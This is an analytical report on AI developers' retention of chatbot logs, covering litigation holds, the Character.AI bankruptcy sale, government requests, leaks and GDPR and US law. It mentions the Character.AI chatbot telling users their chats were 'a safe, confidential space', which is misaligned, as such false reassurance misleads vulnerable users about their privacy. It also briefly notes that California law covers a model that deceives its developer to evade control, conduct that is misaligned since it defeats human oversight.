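A full archive of chats contains much that has nothing to do with safety, and the developer cannot fully control who reads it. Chats can be exposed through a court case, a bankruptcy, a government request, a security failure or an employee. Some of these harms have already happened to chatbot users, while others are only possible so far.

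### Why chats reveal so much

People give a chatbot more background to their questions than they give a search engine, because doing so gets them better answers. Some also confide in it. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that customers of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, typically spend two hours a day on it.

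A chat can reveal private information that the user never stated. Stanford HAI gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. The developer's systems might infer that this person has a health problem, the person might then see advertisements for medication, and the inference could eventually reach an insurer.

Removing users' names does not always protect them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches for researchers, with a number in place of each user's name. Barbaro and Zeller, two *New York Times* reporters, traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia (*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, 2006). Her searches suggested she had several illnesses, but she told the reporters she often looked up medical conditions for her friends.

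Chats often include information about people who haven't agreed to have it kept. Someone who asks for advice about a marriage describes a spouse, and someone who wants help replying to a message may paste in the whole exchange. The other person usually doesn't know that the log exists, so they cannot delete it or opt out. Even if the developer removes the account holder's details, the text may still contain a sister's name, town and diagnosis.

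### Court orders

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI models, and other news organisations later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their journalism. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute over evidence, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, Wang's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. MLex's *OpenAI freed from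 US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

The order covered people with ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and most API customers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions as ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, and API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had no logs from the zero-data-retention customers to preserve.

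OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, under an agreement with the news organisations. It still had to keep the April to September chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. MLex reports that it also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts.

By then the plaintiffs were also asking to see logs. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI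 President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to de-identify the logs and protect users' privacy.

The harm so far is that people lost control over chats they had deleted, which OpenAI had told them would normally be erased within 30 days. There is no public sign that anyone has used the logs to identify a user. But these users were not parties to the lawsuit, and few could have guessed that a newspaper's lawyers might one day want to read their chats.

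Deleting logs carries legal risk for the developer too. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, and a lawyer for several of them accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Developers therefore have a reason to adopt a fixed deletion schedule before any dispute begins, so that the schedule doesn't look like a way to destroy evidence.

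### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and its users' chats were among the assets it proposed to sell. Later that month, the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about whether it could sell chats. But Smalley reports that when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission.

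On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed terms for auctioning Character.AI users' chats. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) sets out their case. The sale would cover chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had talked about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists or doctors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests. The attorneys general pointed out that the company had told users it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration".

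The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Developers create scores like these to protect people, but the scores also let a buyer find the most vulnerable users without reading millions of chats.

The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million. It was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI selected it as lead bidder. Its owners were anonymous at first, but *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company later identified its backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's office then withdrew their objections to it as lead bidder.

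Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, which also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. The company says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts and chat histories. It promised that under-18s' accounts and associated data would not transfer, and said the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, with completion expected around the end of the month.

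Excluding minors met one of the states' main demands. For adults, a commitment to high standards is weaker than the contractual duty to honour deletion requests that the states had found missing from the terms. Nobody is known to have misused the chats so far, and the buyer may run the service as before.

An archive can also change hands quickly. Character.AI's founders started it in 2021, about five years before the bankruptcy. Anthropic may keep some users' chats for that long. A larger company may be much less likely to fail, but a user who agrees to long retention is trusting the company's future owners as well as its present managers.

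### Government requests

Governments can ask for the text of a user's chats (content) or for other information about the account (non-content). The table shows how many requests OpenAI received in three half-year periods.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

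The last row comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Content requests increased elevenfold in a year and a half, though ChatGPT's growing popularity probably explains part of that. They remain very rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of the 75 content requests.

These counts do not measure harm. Some of the disclosures presumably helped the police catch dangerous people, which is one of the benefits defenders of retention have in mind. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires either valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms or an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI doesn't seem to accept every claim of an emergency, since only one of the ten emergency requests in late 2025 led to a disclosure.

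The published figures are also incomplete. For US national security requests in 2024, Anthropic gives only a range of 0 to 99, and it publishes that a year late. OpenAI's counts cover government requests, but litigants can also ask for logs. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published instructions for lawyers and individuals who want a user's data for a civil case, and promised to notify the user first where legally possible and appropriate. Such a request could arise in a divorce or an employment dispute.

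Developers also report some users on their own initiative, much more often than they receive government requests. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against known abuse images. A developer can do this when the file arrives, so it doesn't require an archive of old chats.

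The police do not always need developers to keep everyone's logs. Under US law, an agency can ask a developer to preserve a particular user's data for 90 days while the agency seeks permission to see it. If the police identify a suspect quickly, such a request can save that person's logs from deletion.

### Theft and error

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open, without a password, a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a popular chatbot. According to *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information* (2025), the database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz contacted the company.

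A million lines could come from fewer than a million conversations, since one exchange can produce many lines. It is unclear whether anyone else found the database before Wiz did. The confirmed harm is that strangers could read the chats and at least one security company saw some of them. Someone could have used the chats for blackmail or fraud, but Wiz did not report any cases of either.

The logs dated from 6 January and were only about three weeks old, so a 30-day retention period would not have protected them. Shorter retention mostly reduces how much a leak can expose. If people write at a steady rate, a developer that keeps chats for 18 months holds about 18 times as much text as one that keeps them for 30 days. It also holds chats from people who stopped using the service long ago and may have forgotten what they wrote.

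### Employees and contractors

Some people must be able to read logs to investigate incidents. At Google, those with access include outside reviewers. OpenAI set much tighter limits on the chats it preserved for the *New York Times* case. Only a "small, audited" legal and security team could access them, and only to meet legal obligations.

"Audited" usually means that the system records who opened which log and when, and that someone else checks these records. A stricter system also requires staff to give a reason before they open a log, and alerts a supervisor when someone opens an unusual number of them. Outsiders can rarely verify how well these controls work.

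A case involving home cameras shows what can happen when a company does not monitor employees' access to user data. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *FTC Says Ring Employees Illegally Surveilled Customers* (2023), an employee of the camera maker Ring spent months watching thousands of videos of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. He stopped only after a colleague noticed. Ring later restricted access but could not work out how many other employees had done the same, because it had not monitored who was watching. A curious employee could search stored chats for a former partner or a celebrity in much the same way. Access records can also fail unnoticed, as OpenAI's audit logs for its API customers did for about three months.

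Access to logs is harder to restrict when the developer keeps them for safety research. Only a few people need to read a log kept for a lawsuit, but an archive for studying unforeseen questions is more useful if many researchers can search it. Tools such as Clio reduce this conflict between privacy and usefulness because most researchers then see only descriptions of clusters of similar conversations.

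### Which routes can security measures close?

Developers can reasonably reply that good security makes much of this unlikely. A password would have kept strangers out of DeepSeek's database. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to a thief without the key, and separate keys for different groups of users limit what any one theft exposes. Ring's employee could not have watched thousands of videos if the company had given access only to people who needed it.

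The reply is much weaker for the other routes. The developer usually holds the keys so that it can search the logs, and a court can order it to decrypt them. In a bankruptcy, the keys can pass to the buyer with the data.

| Route | What has happened | What could still happen | Effect of encryption and access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | OpenAI had to keep deleted chats, and a judge ordered it to produce millions of de-identified logs | Someone recognises a user, or a person the user wrote about | Little, except to limit who sees the logs while the case continues |
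| Bankruptcy | A bidder won an auction that included adult users' chats | The buyer resells the chats or uses them to target people | None against the buyer |
| Governments | OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in six months | A repressive government looks for its critics | Little, if the developer can decrypt the logs |
| Theft and error | DeepSeek left chats open to anyone | Blackmail, fraud or publication | Large, if staff set them up correctly |
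| Insiders | A Ring employee spied on customers through their cameras | Staff do the same with chats | Large against casual snooping, smaller against staff whose job is to read logs |

De-identification reduces the risk from all five routes, but the AOL case shows its limits. Only keeping no log protects people fully against all five, and that also gives up the log's value for safety analysis.

### Do people hold back when they expect to be recorded?

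Keeping logs can do harm even if nobody outside the company reads them, because people who expect someone to see their words may not ask for help they need.

The best-known evidence comes from the weeks after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism and found that views fell abruptly after the revelations and that the trend also changed lastingly. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that Google searches fell most for terms that people considered both personally sensitive and likely to interest the government. Neither study was an experiment, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 would have raised the figures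 from before the revelations.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about seeking help, though it concerns doctors. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, had 562 teenagers listen to a recording of a doctor's visit. Some heard the doctor promise confidentiality and others did not. The promise raised the share willing to talk about sex, drugs or mental health from 39% to about 47%, and the share willing to come back from 53% to 67%.

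The researchers also found that 72% of the teenagers said they would return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, compared with 62% when the doctor explained that there were exceptions. AI developers' promises always have exceptions, for safety and legal reasons among others. However, the teenagers were only saying what they would do, and the difference might be smaller in practice.

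People may also speak more frankly to a machine because they think no person is involved. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 people talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it. Someone who learns that human reviewers may read their chats could become less open.

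All of this is only indirect evidence about chatbots. Many people tell chatbots private things even though their conversations are kept for a long time, perhaps because they don't know this or don't mind. Some have been misled, as Character.AI's users were when the chatbot told them that their conversations were confidential. If people share private things because they don't know how long their conversations are kept, clearer notices would be fairer to them but might also make more of them hold back.

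Self-censorship matters most for safety when someone is in danger. If a person with suicidal thoughts decides not to mention them, the chatbot cannot give a helpful reply and the developer's classifiers have nothing to flag. Expecting to be recorded may also deter people who want help with a crime, which is a benefit. However, determined ones can run an open-weight model on their own computer, which leaves the developer no log. In both cases, the logs underrepresent the people with the most to hide or fear, so researchers who use them to estimate how often users are in distress or plan to do harm will tend to underestimate it.

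## What does the law say about keeping conversations for unforeseen uses?

The option-value argument depends on uses that nobody can name yet. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any developer that offers a chatbot to people in the EU, requires a company to name its purposes before it collects personal data. In practice, the GDPR allows some unforeseen uses, mostly in research, but it gives companies very little room to keep identifiable conversations without a stated field of use or a deletion rule.

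### Finding a new use and waiting for one

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets out the principles of purpose limitation (paragraph 1(b)), data minimisation (1(c)) and storage limitation (1(e)). A company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It must also be able to prove that it complies with all three principles.

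A Hungarian case about a forgotten database shows how these rules apply together. Digi, an internet and television provider, had a server failure in April 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, an "ethical hacker" accessed data on about 322,000 people and told the company. The country's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority found that the failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach.

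In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered Digi's copying of customer data separately from its storage of the copy. Customers could expect their provider to repair its database, so copying their data for tests could be compatible with Digi's original purpose for collecting it, though the court left the final decision to the Hungarian judges. Keeping the copy after the repairs breached the principle of storage limitation. Digi said it had forgotten to delete the data, but the court found this irrelevant.

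By the same reasoning, a developer has some freedom to find new uses for logs it still has a reason to keep, but much less freedom to keep logs in case a new use appears, as the option-value argument recommends.

The developer also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. For safety work, the most likely one is "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f). The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it. In a 2019 case about security cameras in a Romanian block of flats, the CJEU held that the interest must exist at the time of the processing and cannot be hypothetical, but that residents do not necessarily have to suffer a crime before they install cameras. Similarly, a developer does not have to wait for a disaster before it keeps logs, as long as the threat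 it describes is real.

### Two stated purposes

Suppose one developer keeps conversations "to detect coordinated misuse, for 30 days", and another keeps them "for possible future safety research". The table applies the main GDPR rules to each.

| Rule | "Detect coordinated misuse, for 30 days" | "Possible future safety research" |
|---|---|---|
| Specified purpose, Article 5(1)(b) | Names an activity that the developer already carries out | Names no question or field |
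| Data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c) | The developer can test which data its detection methods need | Nobody can tell which data are unnecessary |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Has a fixed period that a regulator can check against past cases | Has no date and no rule for setting one |
| Legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) | The threat exists now, and users may expect some monitoring | The interest is hypothetical until someone defines it |
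| Erasure, Article 17 | Most logs expire about as soon as the developer could act on a request | The developer would have to grant most requests |

The 30-day purpose is easier to defend under every rule, but a regulator could still ask why the developer needs 30 days rather than 14, and why it keeps every conversation instead of a classifier's score. The developer could reasonably answer that it can recognise some attacks only by comparing many requests, and that the campaigns Anthropic disrupted in 2026 lasted from a few days to a month or more. Recital 49, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, also describes network security as a legitimate interest.

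If a developer says only that it keeps conversations for future safety research, a regulator can't judge whether it keeps too much data or keeps it too long, because that purpose sets no limit on either. The developer could fix much of this by stating a narrower purpose. For example, it could say that it will study whether its models encourage delusions, using a sample without names, and that it will keep the sample for two years and review every six months whether it still needs it.

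A developer that is unsure how it will use its logs could still record how quickly they lose their value to its investigators, calculate a retention period from those records, and defend that period to a regulator, even if it were long. The contractor case at Anthropic, in which the filters were off for eleven months, is evidence that a safety team may need some records for about a year.

### Does safety research get special treatment?

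A developer could reply that the law treats research differently. Article 5 treats further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose and allows the data to be stored longer. Article 17 lets a researcher refuse a deletion request in some cases. These rules apply only if researchers protect people with the safeguards required by Article 89, such as pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes.

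The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, interpreted these provisions in April 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) is a draft for public consultation, so details may change. It lists six signs that work is genuinely scientific:

- a systematic method
- adherence to ethical standards
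- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge or wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

Work that has all six counts as research unless there is reason to think otherwise. A company whose work lacks some of them has to justify calling it research.

A project can qualify even if it has commercial motives. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up qualifies by studying bias in generative AI with a university, submitting to ethical review and publishing a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify, because it shares no results and its marketing staff do the work. The studies that outside groups ran through Anthropic Insights, whose conclusions the company did not control, would probably qualify. Routine tuning of a safety classifier probably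 would not, even though it makes the product safer.

Even for genuine research, the EDPB rules out "storage for generic scientific research purposes without any specification of purpose". A researcher doesn't need a full plan and may name an area of research instead of a project. But the future work has to be reasonably foreseeable, and the researcher has to decide which categories of data the work will need and regularly review whether to keep them. A developer can therefore preserve some option value, but only within a research area it has named.

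Under Article 6(1)(f), the EDPB would often give research "significant weight" when weighing it against users' interests, whether or not the researcher hopes to profit. It is much stricter about deletion requests, which a researcher may refuse only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. That is more likely in a study of a few patients than in one with a very large dataset, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users could rarely refuse.

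Compliance with Article 9 may be the weakest point in the legal case for keeping everyone's chats for research. The article prohibits processing data about health, sexuality, religion or political opinions unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not on the list. The EDPB interprets the prohibition as also covering data from which someone could deduce such facts. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Any large archive of chats contains many such items. The exceptions include explicit consent, and EU or national laws that permit research with suitable protections.

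#### A proposed exemption for AI

These rules may loosen. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position for the "Digital Omnibus", a package that would amend the GDPR. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a new Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interests instead of consent when they develop or operate AI. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also want to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, subject to safeguards. The package is not yet law, because the European Parliament expects to settle its position in about February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

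The Austrian campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan a "digital expropriation". It argues that companies could use almost any personal data they hold, including chats from decades ago, as long as they did so "in the context of AI". The change might affect retention less than noyb fears. Article 88bis would supply a legal basis, but the CJEU held in the Digi case that storage limitation applies in addition to the legal basis requirement, so a developer would still have to explain why it needed a ten-year-old chat.

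### Can people consent to uses that nobody has named?

For decades, medical researchers have often wanted to store blood or tissue in biobanks for studies that nobody has designed yet. Recital 33 of the GDPR lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when researchers cannot fully identify their purposes in advance, which researchers call broad consent.

UK Biobank shows that samples and data kept with broad consent can have option value. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited about 500,000 volunteers, who agreed to let it store their samples and health data for health research in general. Scientists have since sequenced all the volunteers' genomes, which would have been unaffordable when the project began.

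The EDPB, however, considers it too vague to tell people that their data will serve "scientific research." Researchers should name a field, such as cancer medicine, or an expected result, and compensate for the missing detail with stronger protections. The EDPB gives the example of a network of university hospitals that asks patients for broad consent to research in listed medical disciplines. The consent covers data from five years of treatment, after which the hospitals ask again. An ethics committee reviews each study, and the network publishes every new project on a website and sends details to patients who subscribe to its newsletter. If the network adds a discipline, it asks patients to consent to that too.

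A developer could copy most of this by inviting users to donate chats for research on, say, emotional dependence, asking them again after a fixed period, and listing each study publicly. But a biobank volunteer goes to a clinic to contribute to research, while an ordinary chatbot user wants help with a letter or a rash and may click through the terms without reading them. Chats also describe other people by name, and those people haven't agreed to anything. DNA has a milder version of this problem, since it reveals something about the donor's relatives.

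Under the GDPR, a developer could not make such consent a condition of using its chatbot unless the service and the research were closely connected. Users could also withdraw consent, and the developer would then have to delete their data on request unless it had another legal basis for keeping it. An archive built on consent would therefore be smaller and less representative than one built on default storage.

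#### The newborn blood samples

Some parents in the United States have gone to court over the storage of their babies' blood without consent. State laboratories test blood from almost every newborn for rare diseases, and few parents object to the test. But some states then keep the leftover dried blood for years, partly because it is valuable for research.

Five parents sued Texas in 2009 because the state had been storing newborns' blood samples since 2002 without asking parents. Texas settled and agreed to destroy about 5.3 million samples. *The Texas Tribune* reported in 2010 that the state had given about 800 samples to a US military laboratory, which was building a DNA database to help identify missing people. Few parents could have expected this use, though it may be a worthy one.

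Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that, under state law, the health department needed written consent to keep or use newborns' blood samples for anything beyond screening, unless a statute expressly allowed it. The state destroyed about 1.1 million samples in 2014. That year, the legislature also changed the law to let the department keep new samples indefinitely unless parents objected.

Critics of retention can cite the military database, a use nobody had mentioned when the state began storing samples, while defenders can cite the millions of samples that scientists can never replace. But people who care about option value also have a reason to take consent seriously, because Texas and Minnesota lost their options by not asking for it. An AI developer that keeps chats on a doubtful legal basis could be ordered to delete its archive just when researchers had learned how to use it.

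The comparison with newborn blood samples understates the privacy problem in one respect, because people can understand a chat just by reading it, whereas a blood sample reveals little until a laboratory analyses it. On the other hand, an adult user, unlike a newborn, can choose another provider and decide what to disclose.

### Consumers and business customers

A consumer who signs up for a chatbot accepts the developer's terms as they stand, and usually cannot opt out of having conversations stored for safety. Signing up would therefore be weak evidence of consent, which gives developers one reason to rely on other legal bases for that storage.

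Business customers have a different legal position as well as more bargaining power over retention. Under the GDPR, a business that uses an AI service is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to process the data. The developer is then a "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties. So a developer that wanted to search business logs for its own safety research would need its own legal basis.

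The company makes the choice, though, and the logs contain the words of its staff, clients or patients. An employee whose firm has agreed to 18 months of storage may have less control than a consumer who can delete their own conversations.

### How have authorities judged "just in case" retention?

#### Telecoms records

In 2006 the EU required phone and internet companies to keep every customer's traffic and location data for six months to two years, in case the police needed it to investigate serious crime. The CJEU struck down the requirement in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It objected that the rule covered everyone, including people with no connection to crime, and that nothing tied the retention period to how useful the data would be. It also thought such storage was likely to make people feel they were under constant surveillance.

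Governments tried narrower laws, but *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) left national security as the only ground for general retention of such data. An Irish man convicted of murder, partly on the evidence of phone records, challenged the law under which the phone company had kept them. The Court of Justice of the EU (2022) held that even the fight against serious crimes such as murder did not justify keeping everyone's traffic and location data, so showing that an archive has helped once is not enough to justify keeping it.

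The court ruled against the German version even though Germany required companies to keep most of these data for only four or ten weeks, according to SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention*.

The court has been more lenient with less revealing data. Agence Europe's *Court specifies certain requirements relating to storage methods and conditions of access* reports that a 2024 ruling, also in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, lets governments require general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to combat crime. They can do so only if companies store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can combine the two into a picture of someone's private life.

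These judgments do not apply directly to AI developers, because they concern governments that forced companies to keep data for the police. If they did, even storing everyone's chats for 30 days would be legally doubtful. EU law lets a phone company keep some records for its own needs, such as billing, and a developer that looks for attacks on its own service is closer to that position. A chatbot user can also switch providers more easily than a citizen can escape a national law, although this matters less if all the large developers keep logs.

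In another respect, keeping conversation logs is more intrusive than the retention in the telecoms cases, because the logs consist almost entirely of content. The 2006 rule did not allow companies to keep the content of calls or messages, and the CJEU relied on this when it found that the rule left the core of the right to privacy intact.

In a more recent ruling on a private company's own archive, the CJEU held that Meta could not store social network users' data "for an unlimited period for the purpose of targeted advertising", according to the National Law Review. Preventing serious harm is a much weightier purpose than advertising and might justify a longer period, but it would be harder to argue that it justifies an unlimited one.

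#### Amazon's Alexa recordings

The US has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices and enforces a law protecting children under 13 online. In 2023 it brought a case against Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. By default, Amazon kept recordings and transcripts of users' requests forever, even if an account had been inactive for years. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles.

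The US government's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) argues that none of Amazon's three reasons for keeping children's recordings required storing them indefinitely. Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to respond to the child's request, and it could let parents review what their children had said without keeping recordings forever. The complaint asserts that improving Alexa's speech recognition did not require indefinite storage either, but it doesn't explain why, although this is the reason closest to an AI developer's.

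The government also objected to how Amazon handled deletion requests. Until mid-2019, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcripts, which disappeared from the user's screen as if they had been deleted too. It also kept some users' location data after deletion requests. According to the complaint, Amazon retained data "for its own potential use", which is close to the definition of option value. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to recordings, though roughly half had no business need for it.

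Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $25 million, according to the US Department of Justice. Because it settled, no court ruled on the government's three reasons. The claim that Amazon kept recordings for too long also rested on the children's law, while the claims involving adults mainly alleged that it had failed to honour deletion requests. An AI developer that told adult users plainly that it would keep their chats for a long time, and deleted them when asked, would be in a stronger position than Amazon was.

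Safety could also count for more under US law than product improvement did. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A developer could therefore argue that keeping logs prevents more harm than it causes. It would need evidence of the benefit, and few developers have published much.

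### Which laws require developers to keep records?

Some laws instead require organisations to keep logs. The EU's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, education or access to essential services. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the relevant events are those that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period "of at least six months", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

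Neither minimum overrides the GDPR. Article 19 allows for a different period where other laws set one, and mentions data protection law in particular.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An ordinary consumer chatbot is not a high-risk system unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses, so these articles do not cover most of the conversations in this debate.

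Article 12 refers to "events" and does not mention full conversations. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, it requires a record of the input that produced a match. For other systems, providers have to work out what they need to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) notes that current logging typically includes inputs and outputs, and argues that this is not enough when people and AI systems work together. Many failures come from confusion about who was responsible for a task or whether anyone checked the result, and a complete transcript might not show either.

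#### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time in the worst cases. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. The 2026 amendments did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, these developers should keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years.

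Two US states have similar laws for developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to evade control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The report needs only a short, plain description. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours.

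These laws give developers a practical reason to keep logs, since a company that has deleted them may struggle to explain what caused an accident. But the laws require a developer to report incidents it knows about, not to store everyone's conversations in order to discover more.

#### Child protection and lawsuits

US law requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the contents of the report for a year. The provider must also preserve other reasonably accessible files that give context, which could include the surrounding conversation. It does not have to search for abuse material, and the duty applies only to what it has found.

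A legal hold can require a company to keep much more, which may include complete conversations. Under US court rules, a company that is in a lawsuit, or can foresee one, has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. This duty suspends ordinary deletion, as happened when *The New York Times* obtained a preservation order against OpenAI. The GDPR makes an exception to the right to erasure for legal claims. But the duty to preserve evidence concerns a particular dispute, so the possibility that someone might sue one day does not justify keeping everything.

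| Duty | What the company has to keep or report | Minimum storage | Does it require full conversation text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Events in high-risk systems | 6 months | Not expressly |
| AI Act, serious incidents | A report on the incident and its causes | None for ordinary logs | No, though investigators may need it |
| California and New York incident laws | A description of the incident | None for ordinary logs | No |
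| US child-protection law | Reported material and files that give context | 1 year | Sometimes, for reported cases |
| Legal hold | Evidence relevant to a dispute | Until the duty ends | Yes, if the text is relevant |

The law requires developers to keep conversation text only after a specific event, such as a report or a lawsuit. None of these duties requires a developer to keep the full text of all its users' chats in case it becomes useful.

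### State limits on retention

Several US states also restrict how much data companies may keep. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business to tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it decides. The business may not keep the information longer than is "reasonably necessary" for the purpose it disclosed. As under the GDPR, a business that discloses a vague purpose has little basis for defending the retention period if someone questions it.

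California lets a business refuse a consumer's request to delete data to the extent that keeping the data is reasonably necessary and proportionate for protecting security. The business can also refuse if deletion would seriously impair public or peer-reviewed research, but only if the consumer has given informed consent. A developer therefore has a better claim to keep a suspected attacker's log than to keep an ordinary user's log for a future study.

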